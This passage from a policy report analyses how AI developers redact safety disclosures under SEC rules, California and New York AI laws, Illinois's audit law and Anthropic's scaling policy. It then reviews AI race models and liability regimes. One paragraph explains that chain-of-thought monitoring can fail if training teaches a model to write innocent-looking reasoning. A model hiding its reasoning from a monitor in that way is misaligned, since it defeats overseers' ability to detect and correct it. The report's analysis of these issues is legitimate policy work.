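If a legislature copied the SEC's rule on contracts but replaced the investor with a safety official, the developer could not redact the cost and the method, because both are material to the official. The public would then receive instructions for making models more dangerous. If the rule instead allowed developers to redact anything useful to competitors, they could hide the facts that matter most. Anthropic did something close to this with a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

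Safety researchers face the same problem with less alarming secrets. Some developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The reliability of this method depends partly on how the model was trained, because penalizing suspicious-looking reasoning may teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning instead. Outsiders can't judge the safeguard without knowing something about the training, which developers regard as one of their main trade secrets.

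A law could keep the bargain for officials and relax it for the public. The developer would confidentially give the official every fact a reasonable safety official would consider important, including the approximate cost and general method in the biology case. The public version would include the test result but not the method. The developer could keep the exact recipe unless the official had a particular reason to ask for it, which would also limit the damage if the official's computers were hacked. This arrangement would only reduce the problem, because competitors could still learn from the public result that such a gain is possible.

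### Redaction under the state AI laws

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to comply with the law, such as its framework and transparency reports. Redactions must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

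SB 53's redaction clause is stricter than the SEC's rule in some ways. A trade secret must generally have economic value because others don't know it, whereas the SEC now requires only that the company treat the information as private. SB 53 also requires a reason for the particular redaction, while a company filing a contract with the SEC can use the same standard notice each time.

SB 53 is much looser about importance because it sets no materiality limit. A developer may redact even the most alarming fact in a report if secrecy is necessary on one of the permitted grounds. This makes sense for public safety, but it is harder to defend for trade secrets, because the clause does not require the developer to weigh the value of the secret against what the public would lose. IAS 37 also allows a company to withhold important information if it says so and explains why, but only in extremely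 rare cases, and an auditor checks the accounts. SB 53 neither limits redactions to rare cases nor requires an auditor to check them.

The developer also decides for itself whether national security requires a redaction, whereas Rule 171 would require a statement from an agency. A developer may honestly believe that a result would help a foreign army, but it also has a commercial reason to believe this about results that would embarrass it.

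If the developer in the biology example reported its trial in California, it could redact the training method as a trade secret and a danger to the public, and explain that it had removed "technical details that could help others reproduce the capability". That seems right, but it might also remove the $2 million figure as a trade secret, and the public would not learn how easily others could repeat the work. The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send the full text to an official, and it gives officials no right to ask for it. The attorney general could seek the full text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but someone would first have to suspect that the redaction was improper.

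The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this clause almost word for word. The version that lawmakers passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. The 2026 amendments replaced that arrangement with California's. However, New York's new office can adopt rules to carry out the Act "as needed", while California's emergency office has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York might use this power to require access to unredacted documents, though a developer could argue that a rule can't restore what the legislature removed.

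Both states also receive some reports in confidence and exempt them from their public-records laws. In California, a citizen or competitor can't use a records request to obtain a developer's incident reports or its summaries of risks from internal use. The New York exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the Act elsewhere requires the office to set up a confidential channel for these reports.

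California and New York differ slightly on how officials share reports with other parts of government. California's officials "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before they pass on an incident report. New York's office "may consider" those risks, and it can also pass on the summaries of internal-use risks. New York's looser rule makes it easier for a federal agency with expertise to see the reports, but each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak.

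California's emergency office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office must report to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028. Aggregation protects an individual company only if the total covers enough companies. There are only a handful of large developers, so if a year has one serious incident, readers may easily guess which developer had it. An official who wanted to prevent this might remove so much that readers would learn very little from the report.

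A disclosure law with no redaction clause may be challenged in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would destroy its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI has appealed, and the ruling does not settle whether the law is valid, but it suggests that a developer can't defeat a disclosure requirement simply by calling the information a trade secret.

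### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, lets the company redact its Risk Reports on broader grounds than California's. Anthropic may redact to meet legal obligations, including its contracts with other companies, and to protect public safety, personal privacy or intellectual property, which includes any "confidential business information". The list of grounds is not exhaustive. The company promises to minimize redactions, disclose each one and try to give a short reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

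Unlike the state laws, the policy has a test for when redactions are extensive enough that they can trigger an outside review. A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. This is close to the Supreme Court's 1976 definition of materiality, with a safety researcher in place of the investor. However, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the missing facts, whereas securities law would.

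At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic then receives almost the whole report, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any missing passage bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. If a reader learned that the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic about a biological risk and that the relevant evidence is redacted, the reader would at least have reason to distrust the report's conclusion.

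| | Contracts filed with the SEC | California and New York AI laws | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What may the company hide?** | Information it treats as private | Trade secrets, and whatever security, safety or another law requires it to hide | Confidential business information, and much else |
| **Can it hide important facts?** | No | Yes, if necessary | Yes, but this can trigger an outside review |
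| **What does it tell readers?** | Where the gaps are, with a standard notice | The character of the redaction and the reason, where possible | That each redaction exists, usually with a short reason |
| **Who can check the full text?** | SEC staff, on request | No one by right under the redaction clause | More than 200 employees, and sometimes outside reviewers |

The review is compulsory only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This leaves a large gap, because a heavily redacted report about biological weapons would not need a review if none of its models had crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, can ask for a review regardless, but that review may be private.

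Anthropic also decides whether its own report is significantly redacted. The report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust judges that it is. At least 200 employees see the final unredacted version and can object if they think the public one is misleading. Employees who understand the evidence are well placed to notice a bad redaction, but they may own shares in the company and would have to challenge their employer. SEC staff don't have these conflicts, but they would understand far less of the evidence.

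The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it. A state could make its best parts compulsory by requiring a review whenever redactions remove something important about any catastrophic risk, and by letting an official choose the reviewer. It could also put a time limit on redactions, as the SEC's older procedure does. Under SB 53, a redaction never expires, and the developer may destroy the full text after five years. A yearly check would suit AI better, because training methods can become common knowledge within months. Once competitors had published a method, the developer would have to restore the redacted passage unless it still endangered the public.

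## How much competitors learn from disclosures, and what that means in an AI race

Companies redact their contracts because they expect competitors to read them. Economists have measured some of what competitors learn this way and what the secrecy costs. The secrecy is puzzling in theory because, in the simplest case, a company with good news should publish it even if no law requires it.

### Why silence usually looks bad

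Suppose many AI developers each have a model that nobody outside has seen. Each model is worth between 0 and 1 (in hundreds of billions of dollars, say), every value is equally likely, and a developer can prove its model's value for free. If everyone stays silent, investors pay the average, 0.5. Every developer whose model is worth more than 0.5 therefore gains by proving it. Investors then know that the remaining models are worth between 0 and 0.5, so they pay 0.25, and the developers with models worth more than 0.25 prove their value too. This continues until every developer has disclosed except the one with the worst model, which has nothing to gain.

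Economists call this process unravelling. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, traces it to papers that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom wrote around 1980.

Real companies keep plenty to themselves. Verrecchia's explanation, from 1983, is that disclosure has a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because competitors learn from what it publishes. Call this cost c. A developer whose model is worth x gets x − c if it speaks. If only developers worth less than x stay silent, investors pay each of them the average, x/2. The developer at the cut-off is indifferent between the two:

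x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, every developer worth less than 0.2, the bottom fifth, therefore does not disclose. A developer worth 0.15 accepts a price of 0.1, because proving its value would leave it with only 0.05. At a cost of 0.5, no developer discloses. The model fits Wang's finding that companies with much to lose to competitors were more likely to stop giving earnings guidance.

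Investors in the model know that silent companies are the weaker ones, but they can't tell which of them are nearly worthless. Verrecchia describes other reasons companies can stay silent. Investors may not know whether a company has any information to hide, so a developer that never tested its AI system looks the same as one that is hiding a bad result. A company may also delay disclosure because the information becomes less valuable to competitors over time.

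In the model, any disclosure a company makes is truthful by assumption. Some later models allow companies to lie, and in a few of them a company is more believable when it has two audiences. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may also attract competitors, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate.

### When the good news is also dangerous

In Verrecchia's model, the best companies disclose unless the cost of disclosure is very high. This result changes if the best AI models are also dangerous enough to prompt regulation.

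Suppose the models worth more than 0.8 can help amateurs make a pathogen, and officials would block any model they knew could do this, making it worthless. Those developers stay silent. The others still face a disclosure cost of 0.1. Investors now know that a silent developer is either below some cut-off x or in the top fifth, so the average value of the silent developers is:

(x²/2 + 0.18) ÷ (x + 0.2).

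Setting this equal to x − 0.1 gives a cut-off of about 0.54. The silent group has grown from 20% of developers to 74%, and more than a quarter of its members have the dangerous capability. Investors pay 0.44 for a silent developer instead of 0.1 because it might be one of the best, which makes silence attractive to mediocre developers with nothing dangerous to hide.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that officials never find out any other way, but it still shows why market pressure is a poor way to uncover dangerous capabilities. An official could restore some pressure to disclose by requiring the strictest safeguards from every developer that doesn't prove it can do without them. That would give developers with harmless models a reason to speak, but it would come close to requiring approval. If officials don't have this power, the law has to require developers to report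 dangerous capabilities and punish those that hide them.

### What competitors do with a filing

Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2017 that he read the 10-Ks of companies such as Amazon and Apple when he wanted to understand them. The SEC's servers record the internet address behind each download from EDGAR, so researchers can check how common this is. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, matched addresses to their owners and followed 579 companies from 2004 to 2015. Each of the 252,370 observations in their main sample is the number of one competitor's filings that a company downloaded in one year. The average is about one and the median is zero, so companies ignore most of their minor competitors and study a few.

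Companies seem to act on what they read. When a company's downloads of a competitor's filings were one standard deviation higher, the odds that it would buy that competitor the next year were 55% to 61% higher. The odds of buying any particular competitor are tiny, so the absolute increase was small. Companies also moved their investment and research spending closer to that of the competitors they read about, but their products tended to become less similar unless they had been very different at the start.

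The study can't show that the filings caused these decisions. A company that has already decided to buy a competitor will download its filings, and downloads did peak in the month of the announcement. Bernard and colleagues used two outside shocks to test why companies read filings. In one, companies downloaded about 13% fewer of their competitors' filings after import tariff cuts reduced their own investment opportunities. That is good evidence that companies read more when they have opportunities to invest, but not that reading changes what they do. The result on research spending also depends somewhat on a few extreme values.

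If AI developers behave similarly, a disclosure about spending could affect competitors as much as one about capabilities. Although a 10-K won't explain how to train a model, a developer that learns its competitor has doubled its computing budget may feel it has to do the same, even if it builds a different product.

### What secrecy costs a company

Keeping secrets from competitors can make a company's shares harder to trade. Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found in *Redacted Disclosure* that when companies redacted their material contracts, share turnover fell and dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, which they do when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. Companies redacted more often when they were in competitive industries or losing money, and less often when they were issuing long-term debt. This pattern fits a trade-off between hiding information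 from competitors and reassuring lenders, though a company that is losing money may also have bad contract terms to hide.

The competitive harm from disclosure is easier to see when a company first sells shares. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) covers 2,199 companies that went public from 1996 to 2011. About 40% redacted at least one material contract, hiding details such as prices, specifications and deadlines. These companies were younger, spent more on research and faced more competition than those that redacted nothing.

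New shares usually rise on their first day, which means the company could have charged more for them. The average rise was about 21%, and redaction added roughly seven percentage points. For a company selling $10 billion of shares, those seven points would give the first buyers about $700 million that the company could have raised. Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and their share prices were more volatile for three years.

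Yet over those three years the same companies earned higher profits and grew faster than others in their industries. Protecting their secrets may have helped, or stronger companies may have had more secrets worth protecting. Insiders at redacting companies also sold their shares more slowly, which suggests the companies weren't hiding bad news. The results might look worse for companies that redact today, since most no longer need the SEC's permission first.

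Companies may also replace what they hide with something less revealing. *Disclosure Substitution* presents a model in which managers who withhold details from a required report are more likely to volunteer a summary figure, such as an earnings forecast. An AI developer could similarly redact details of how it trained a model and publish an impressive benchmark score. Investors might be satisfied with the score, but a safety official would learn much less from it than from the missing details.

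Companies that redact information pay more to raise money from investors, which gives them a reason not to redact too much. The public has no similar way to penalize an AI developer for hiding a dangerous capability.

### Less innovation, or innovation elsewhere

In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke tested whether competitors gain as much from a company's disclosures as that company loses. They used size thresholds in European rules on publishing accounts and a German reform that tightened enforcement. Companies that had to publish their accounts innovated less. Others learned from the accounts, but not enough to make up for the drop in the number of innovating companies, and innovation became more concentrated among a few large ones.

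So mandatory reporting seems to do some of both. The study covers financial accounts, which reveal less about a technology than a capability report would, so the effect on AI developers could be larger. But many of the companies in the study are small and have a single product, so their accounts reveal their profit margins. Large developers have less to lose from that kind of disclosure.

### Why an AI race is different

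In all of this research, most of the harm from informing a competitor falls on the company that discloses. In an AI race, the competitor's response can also hurt people outside both companies. A developer that learns it has fallen behind may shorten its safety tests to catch up, and the leader may then shorten its own to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments might reason similarly and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to develop AI less safely, though people may behave differently when real companies and careers are at stake.

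Nobody has good field data on how disclosure affects an AI race, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. Their conclusions differ, mainly because of different assumptions about what competitors learn and whether they can respond.

### A race that the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range that starts at 0, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

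In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a competitor's success depends on the team's enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers losing to a competitor as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, everything depends on the leader's advantage. To overtake a leader with safety level s and a capability advantage of d, the second team must cut its own safety level to just below s − d. That is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − enmity). The leader can therefore be only as safe as the point where the second team stops wanting to overtake:

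s − d = s × (1 − enmity), so s = d ÷ enmity.

With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an advantage of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. If the advantage is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take big risks because they expect to be behind, while strong teams can be careful. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Teams that don't even know their own capability all choose the same safety level, and they are more cautious because they can't tell whether a risk would help them win.

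The table applies the model's formulas to a race between two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Letting each team see the other's position makes the race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second. Ignorance is safest in both, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger. With five teams instead of two in the first case, the chance of disaster is 60% even under complete ignorance.

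In this model, capability means skill at building AI, and the teams already know exactly how dangerous each level of safety is. A real test of whether an AI can help with biological weapons can also reveal a danger that the developer had underestimated, a benefit the model leaves out. The first two columns are therefore not an argument against testing, even though a developer that tests its AI learns its own capability.

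### When luck matters

Real races are less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. They model two states developing a military technology, and call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The probability that state 1 wins is:

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

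Each state's k is its capability minus its safety level, and m measures how decisive a lead in k is. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6.

Learning a competitor's position can now make states compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. The reduction in competition is stronger when luck matters a lot, because giving up safety then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly. In the plotted example, which assumes strong enmity, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6, and more dangerous above that. Not knowing one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it privately.

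The risk also rises if the eventual loser can cause a disaster, for instance through its own tests. This version probably fits AI developers better, since a company can have an accident during a training run whether or not it later wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union's lead in satellites was real but small, and after it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States sped up its own delayed program and launched one four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race.

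These cases show how the theory could work, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, and other explanations are possible. South Africa's neighbors, for example, might have been unable to build nuclear weapons even if they had known about South Africa's. The missile case is still a useful warning for AI, because a developer that exaggerates its progress to investors may frighten competitors into a race that accurate information would have prevented.

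A lead can also affect whether the side that is behind uses a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In the paper, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Anything that helps it catch up could therefore lead it to deploy the technology before it is safe.

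### Seeing whether a competitor has slowed down

The teams in these models choose a safety level once and can't react to each other later. In two newer models, companies can respond to each other, and transparency plays a larger role in keeping a race safe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster grows as the most advanced model improves, and ends when development ends. Each company profits from being ahead, but past a certain point each would rather stop if the other does too.

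If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither develops further after that. Competition for market share still leads them to develop further before stopping. With one set of the paper's parameter values, they stop after about 1.0 unit of development without this competition, but can reach about 3.5 units when it is fairly strong.

If a company learns too slowly that its competitor has stopped, the competitor falls behind while the company carries on. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Learning sooner makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for the other to do so. If the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore remove the chance of an early stop, and a larger improvement can restore it.

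*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race in which companies can slow down and speed up again. A disaster becomes possible only when the best model gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Companies race anyway if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, a company may profit from waiting for safety research to catch up, even without a law. Hiding internal models makes this waiting harder to sustain. If competitors learn about a new model only when its developer releases it six months later, the developer can use that time to build a large lead before anyone responds.

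*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a catastrophe that hurts every competitor equally cancels out of each one's decision to wait or deploy, however large it is. If so, telling competitors about a danger would not slow them down. The disagreement is over whether a company believes that waiting would make it safer. A leader whose own model creates most of the risk has a reason to wait, but a company that expects someone else to deploy the same thing next month has much less reason to.

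These newer models are the best argument for some openness between competitors, but in them the most useful thing to know is whether a competitor is still advancing. Competitors can't learn this from a confidential report to an official alone. But the official could publicly confirm that each developer had kept to an agreed pause, without publishing test scores.

### A capability, a lead or a method

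A disclosure helps competitors in different ways depending on whether it reveals that a capability exists, how far ahead the developer is, or how the developer achieved it.

Knowing that something is possible saves competitors from wasting effort on a dead end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once the United States and Britain became confident that a bomb was feasible, spending on it rose sharply and American scientists stopped publishing. A report that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold might similarly convince competitors to invest in reaching it. This matters most when the result is surprising, because developers who already expect to reach the threshold within months learn little from the report.

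Competitors can also use the size of a lead to judge whether they need to hurry. Race models give different results on whether publishing it would help, since competitors may stop taking risks if they learn that the lead is large but take more if they learn that it is small. Correcting an exaggerated lead could prevent a panic, as it might have done with the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. An official who knows every developer's position could decide whether a correction would help, but a rule requiring all developers to publish precise rankings would apply even when the race was close.

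Publishing a method gives competitors the capability itself, or at least a shortcut to it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if a published method cuts the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 when enmity is 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. The risk rises because the leader has less room for precautions, even though nobody has misjudged the race. Criminals may also be able to use the method, and nobody can take it back.

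Companies treat methods and other details as the most sensitive part of a disclosure. The companies Boone studied disclosed that their contracts existed but hid the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same with their cryptography findings. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models companies that can choose whether to reveal a partial success, which would help competitors complete the same step. In the model, companies unsure of the problem's difficulty reveal a partial success only if it comes soon after the race begins. The physicists who stopped publishing once a bomb looked feasible followed a similar pattern.

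Revealing the method therefore looks more harmful than revealing either of the other two, both for the developer and for everyone else. None of the studies compares all three directly, so this is an inference from the models and from what companies choose to hide. It also applies only to methods that make AI models more capable. If a developer finds a cheap way to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, publishing it lets competitors become safer without slowing down, which lowers everyone's risk of a disaster.

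## What makes disclosures truthful: liability, certification and audit

Securities law has to enforce the truthful disclosure that economists often assume in their models. It lets investors sue over false filings, requires executives to certify their company's filings, and requires an outside firm to audit the accounts. The state AI laws rely mainly on modest fines, and of the three main ones, only Illinois's requires an independent audit.

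### Who pays when a filing is false

Liability is strictest for the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains a false statement of material fact or omits a material fact that the rules require. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability if they prove that they took reasonable care to check the document.

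Section 11 also covers experts, usually auditors, who let the company name them as the source of part of the document. If a developer included an outside evaluator's safety findings in its prospectus on those terms, buyers could sue the evaluator as well.

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $70 when a false claim it made comes to light. Buyers could seek damages of up to $30 a share, or $3 billion in total, though the company can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

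Rule 10b-5 covers far more statements, from annual reports to podcasts, but is harder for investors to use. Investors must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, that the investors relied on the statement when trading, and that it caused their loss. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance because the price reflects public statements. Since 1995, investors have also had to set out facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. They normally can't demand the company's documents until a judge lets the case proceed. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

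Suppose a developer states that its model gives novices no real help with a dangerous biological task, but the model helps a great deal and testers missed this because they used poor prompts. If the claim was material and appeared in the registration statement, the company could be liable under section 11 despite its good faith. It would probably win a suit under Rule 10b-5, unless someone had warned managers about the prompts.

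### Signatures, controls and auditors

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every 10-K and 10-Q that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. An executive who willfully signs a certification knowing that the report breaks the rules can face 20 years in prison.

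The two executives also certify that the company has procedures for bringing important information, financial or otherwise, to their attention. At a listed AI developer, these procedures should get a potentially material test result from the safety team to the people drafting the next 10-Q. Managers must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at most larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on those controls.

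The company pays the private firm that audits it, which is an obvious weakness. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Sarbanes-Oxley stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish audit firms, under the SEC's supervision.

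Since 2010, the SEC has also had to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. One award in 2023 was almost $279 million.

### "We expect future models to speed up our research"

Companies would publish few forecasts if investors could sue over every one that failed. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which protects companies from private lawsuits but not from the SEC. It covers a forecast if the company labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, where buyers have little public record to judge a company's forecasts against.

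Judges also dismiss legal claims based on puffery, meaning optimistic statements too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on, such as "our models are world-class".

A developer that wrote "we expect future models to speed up our research" in a 10-Q would be well protected. It could warn that chips might run short or that the models might make serious mistakes, and it could argue that the sentence is puffery because it gives no amount or date. The developer would be more exposed if it wrote "our current models have doubled the pace of our research, and we expect future ones to do more". The first half of that sentence describes the present, so the safe harbor wouldn't cover it, and the company's own records could prove it false.

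In an IPO prospectus, the developer would lose the safe harbor for the original sentence too. It could still argue that the sentence was puffery, or rely on an older doctrine under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If the developer's latest trial had found that its models slowed researchers down, "we expect" would imply a better basis for the forecast than the developer had.

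A safety official would read the same sentence as a warning that development may soon outpace oversight. Protecting vague forecasts makes little sense for that official, who needs measurements, such as how much research the models already do unsupervised.

### Exaggerated AI

The SEC's AI cases have mostly involved small companies that made exaggerated claims about AI. Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and said that it eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 and did not fine it, partly because of its weak finances. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised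 more than $42 million. The agency alleged that contract workers manually completed purchases that he said AI was making.

In *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Diana Connor and Adrienna Huffman of the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, count 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most concerned promotional schemes or public offerings that never happened. Only three involved public companies, all small. The count excludes cases like Presto's, which the SEC settled in its own administrative proceedings.

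These cases confirm that ordinary fraud law covers claims about AI. They are less useful as precedents for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that hid such a capability would be understating what its model can do.

### A second set of records

Developers now describe the same models to investors, the public and state officials. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, argue that this creates a "dual misrepresentation risk". If the accounts differ, a state could penalize the developer under its AI law, and investors could use one account to show that another was false.

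Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. That account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025, a judge let key claims in an investor lawsuit proceed, finding that the gaps between the two accounts were enough to allege that Cruise's statements were false and that it had the state of mind needed for fraud.

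The judge also ruled that investors could sue over the description of the cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term. They couldn't sue over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Capability thresholds could similarly give investors a defined term to sue over when AI developers make claims about their models. A developer that tells investors its model is "below our biological weapons threshold" has made a claim that its test results can contradict.

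Pao and colleagues also warn about words such as "all". For example, a chief executive might claim robust incident reporting for all the company's AI systems even though its transparency report describes a procedure for only one family of models.

The risk is real, but the confidential reports may add less to it than the lawyers suggest. Investors usually have to make a convincing case before they can demand internal documents, and California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests. The Cruise investors could compare the two accounts because the regulators' version had become public. Investors in an AI developer might need a leak or a public investigation before they could do the same. Pao and colleagues cite 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024, so the number of lawsuits has not yet risen sharply.

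### A million dollars a violation

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general therefore doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, which makes a case easier to prove than one under Rule 10b-5. New York's RAISE Act also bans materially false or misleading reports to the state, and Pao and colleagues mention no intent requirement there either.

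The penalties are far smaller than under securities law:

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Most the company can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Buyers of the shares | Their losses, measured from no more than the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses, plus any SEC penalties |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
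| Illinois's law | Illinois's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The $3 billion claim in the share-sale example is 3,000 times as large. But securities damages compensate investors for their losses, so they could be small if a lie endangered the public without affecting the share price.

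New York's Act expressly bars private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's law has no express bar, but only the state's attorney general can seek its civil penalties. California employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, while Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and give employees monthly updates on their reports.

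Copying the SEC's whistleblower rewards would achieve little at these penalty levels. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer might risk shares worth many times that by speaking up.

### What an auditor could check

On July 6, 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier developers. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, and must explain every deviation found. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor also sees the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, which nobody has a right to see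 under the redaction clauses in California and New York.

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations over the RAISE Act, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In September 2026, California set up a framework for verification organizations and a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. MLex (2026) expects both to support audit requirements later.

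Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that a register still leaves open what the auditors should check against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards, but no such standards exist for AI capabilities. One developer might test novices for a day and another for a month, and both could accurately report that their models gave little help. Auditing whether developers follow their own frameworks won't fix this, because a developer can fully comply with a framework that promises little.

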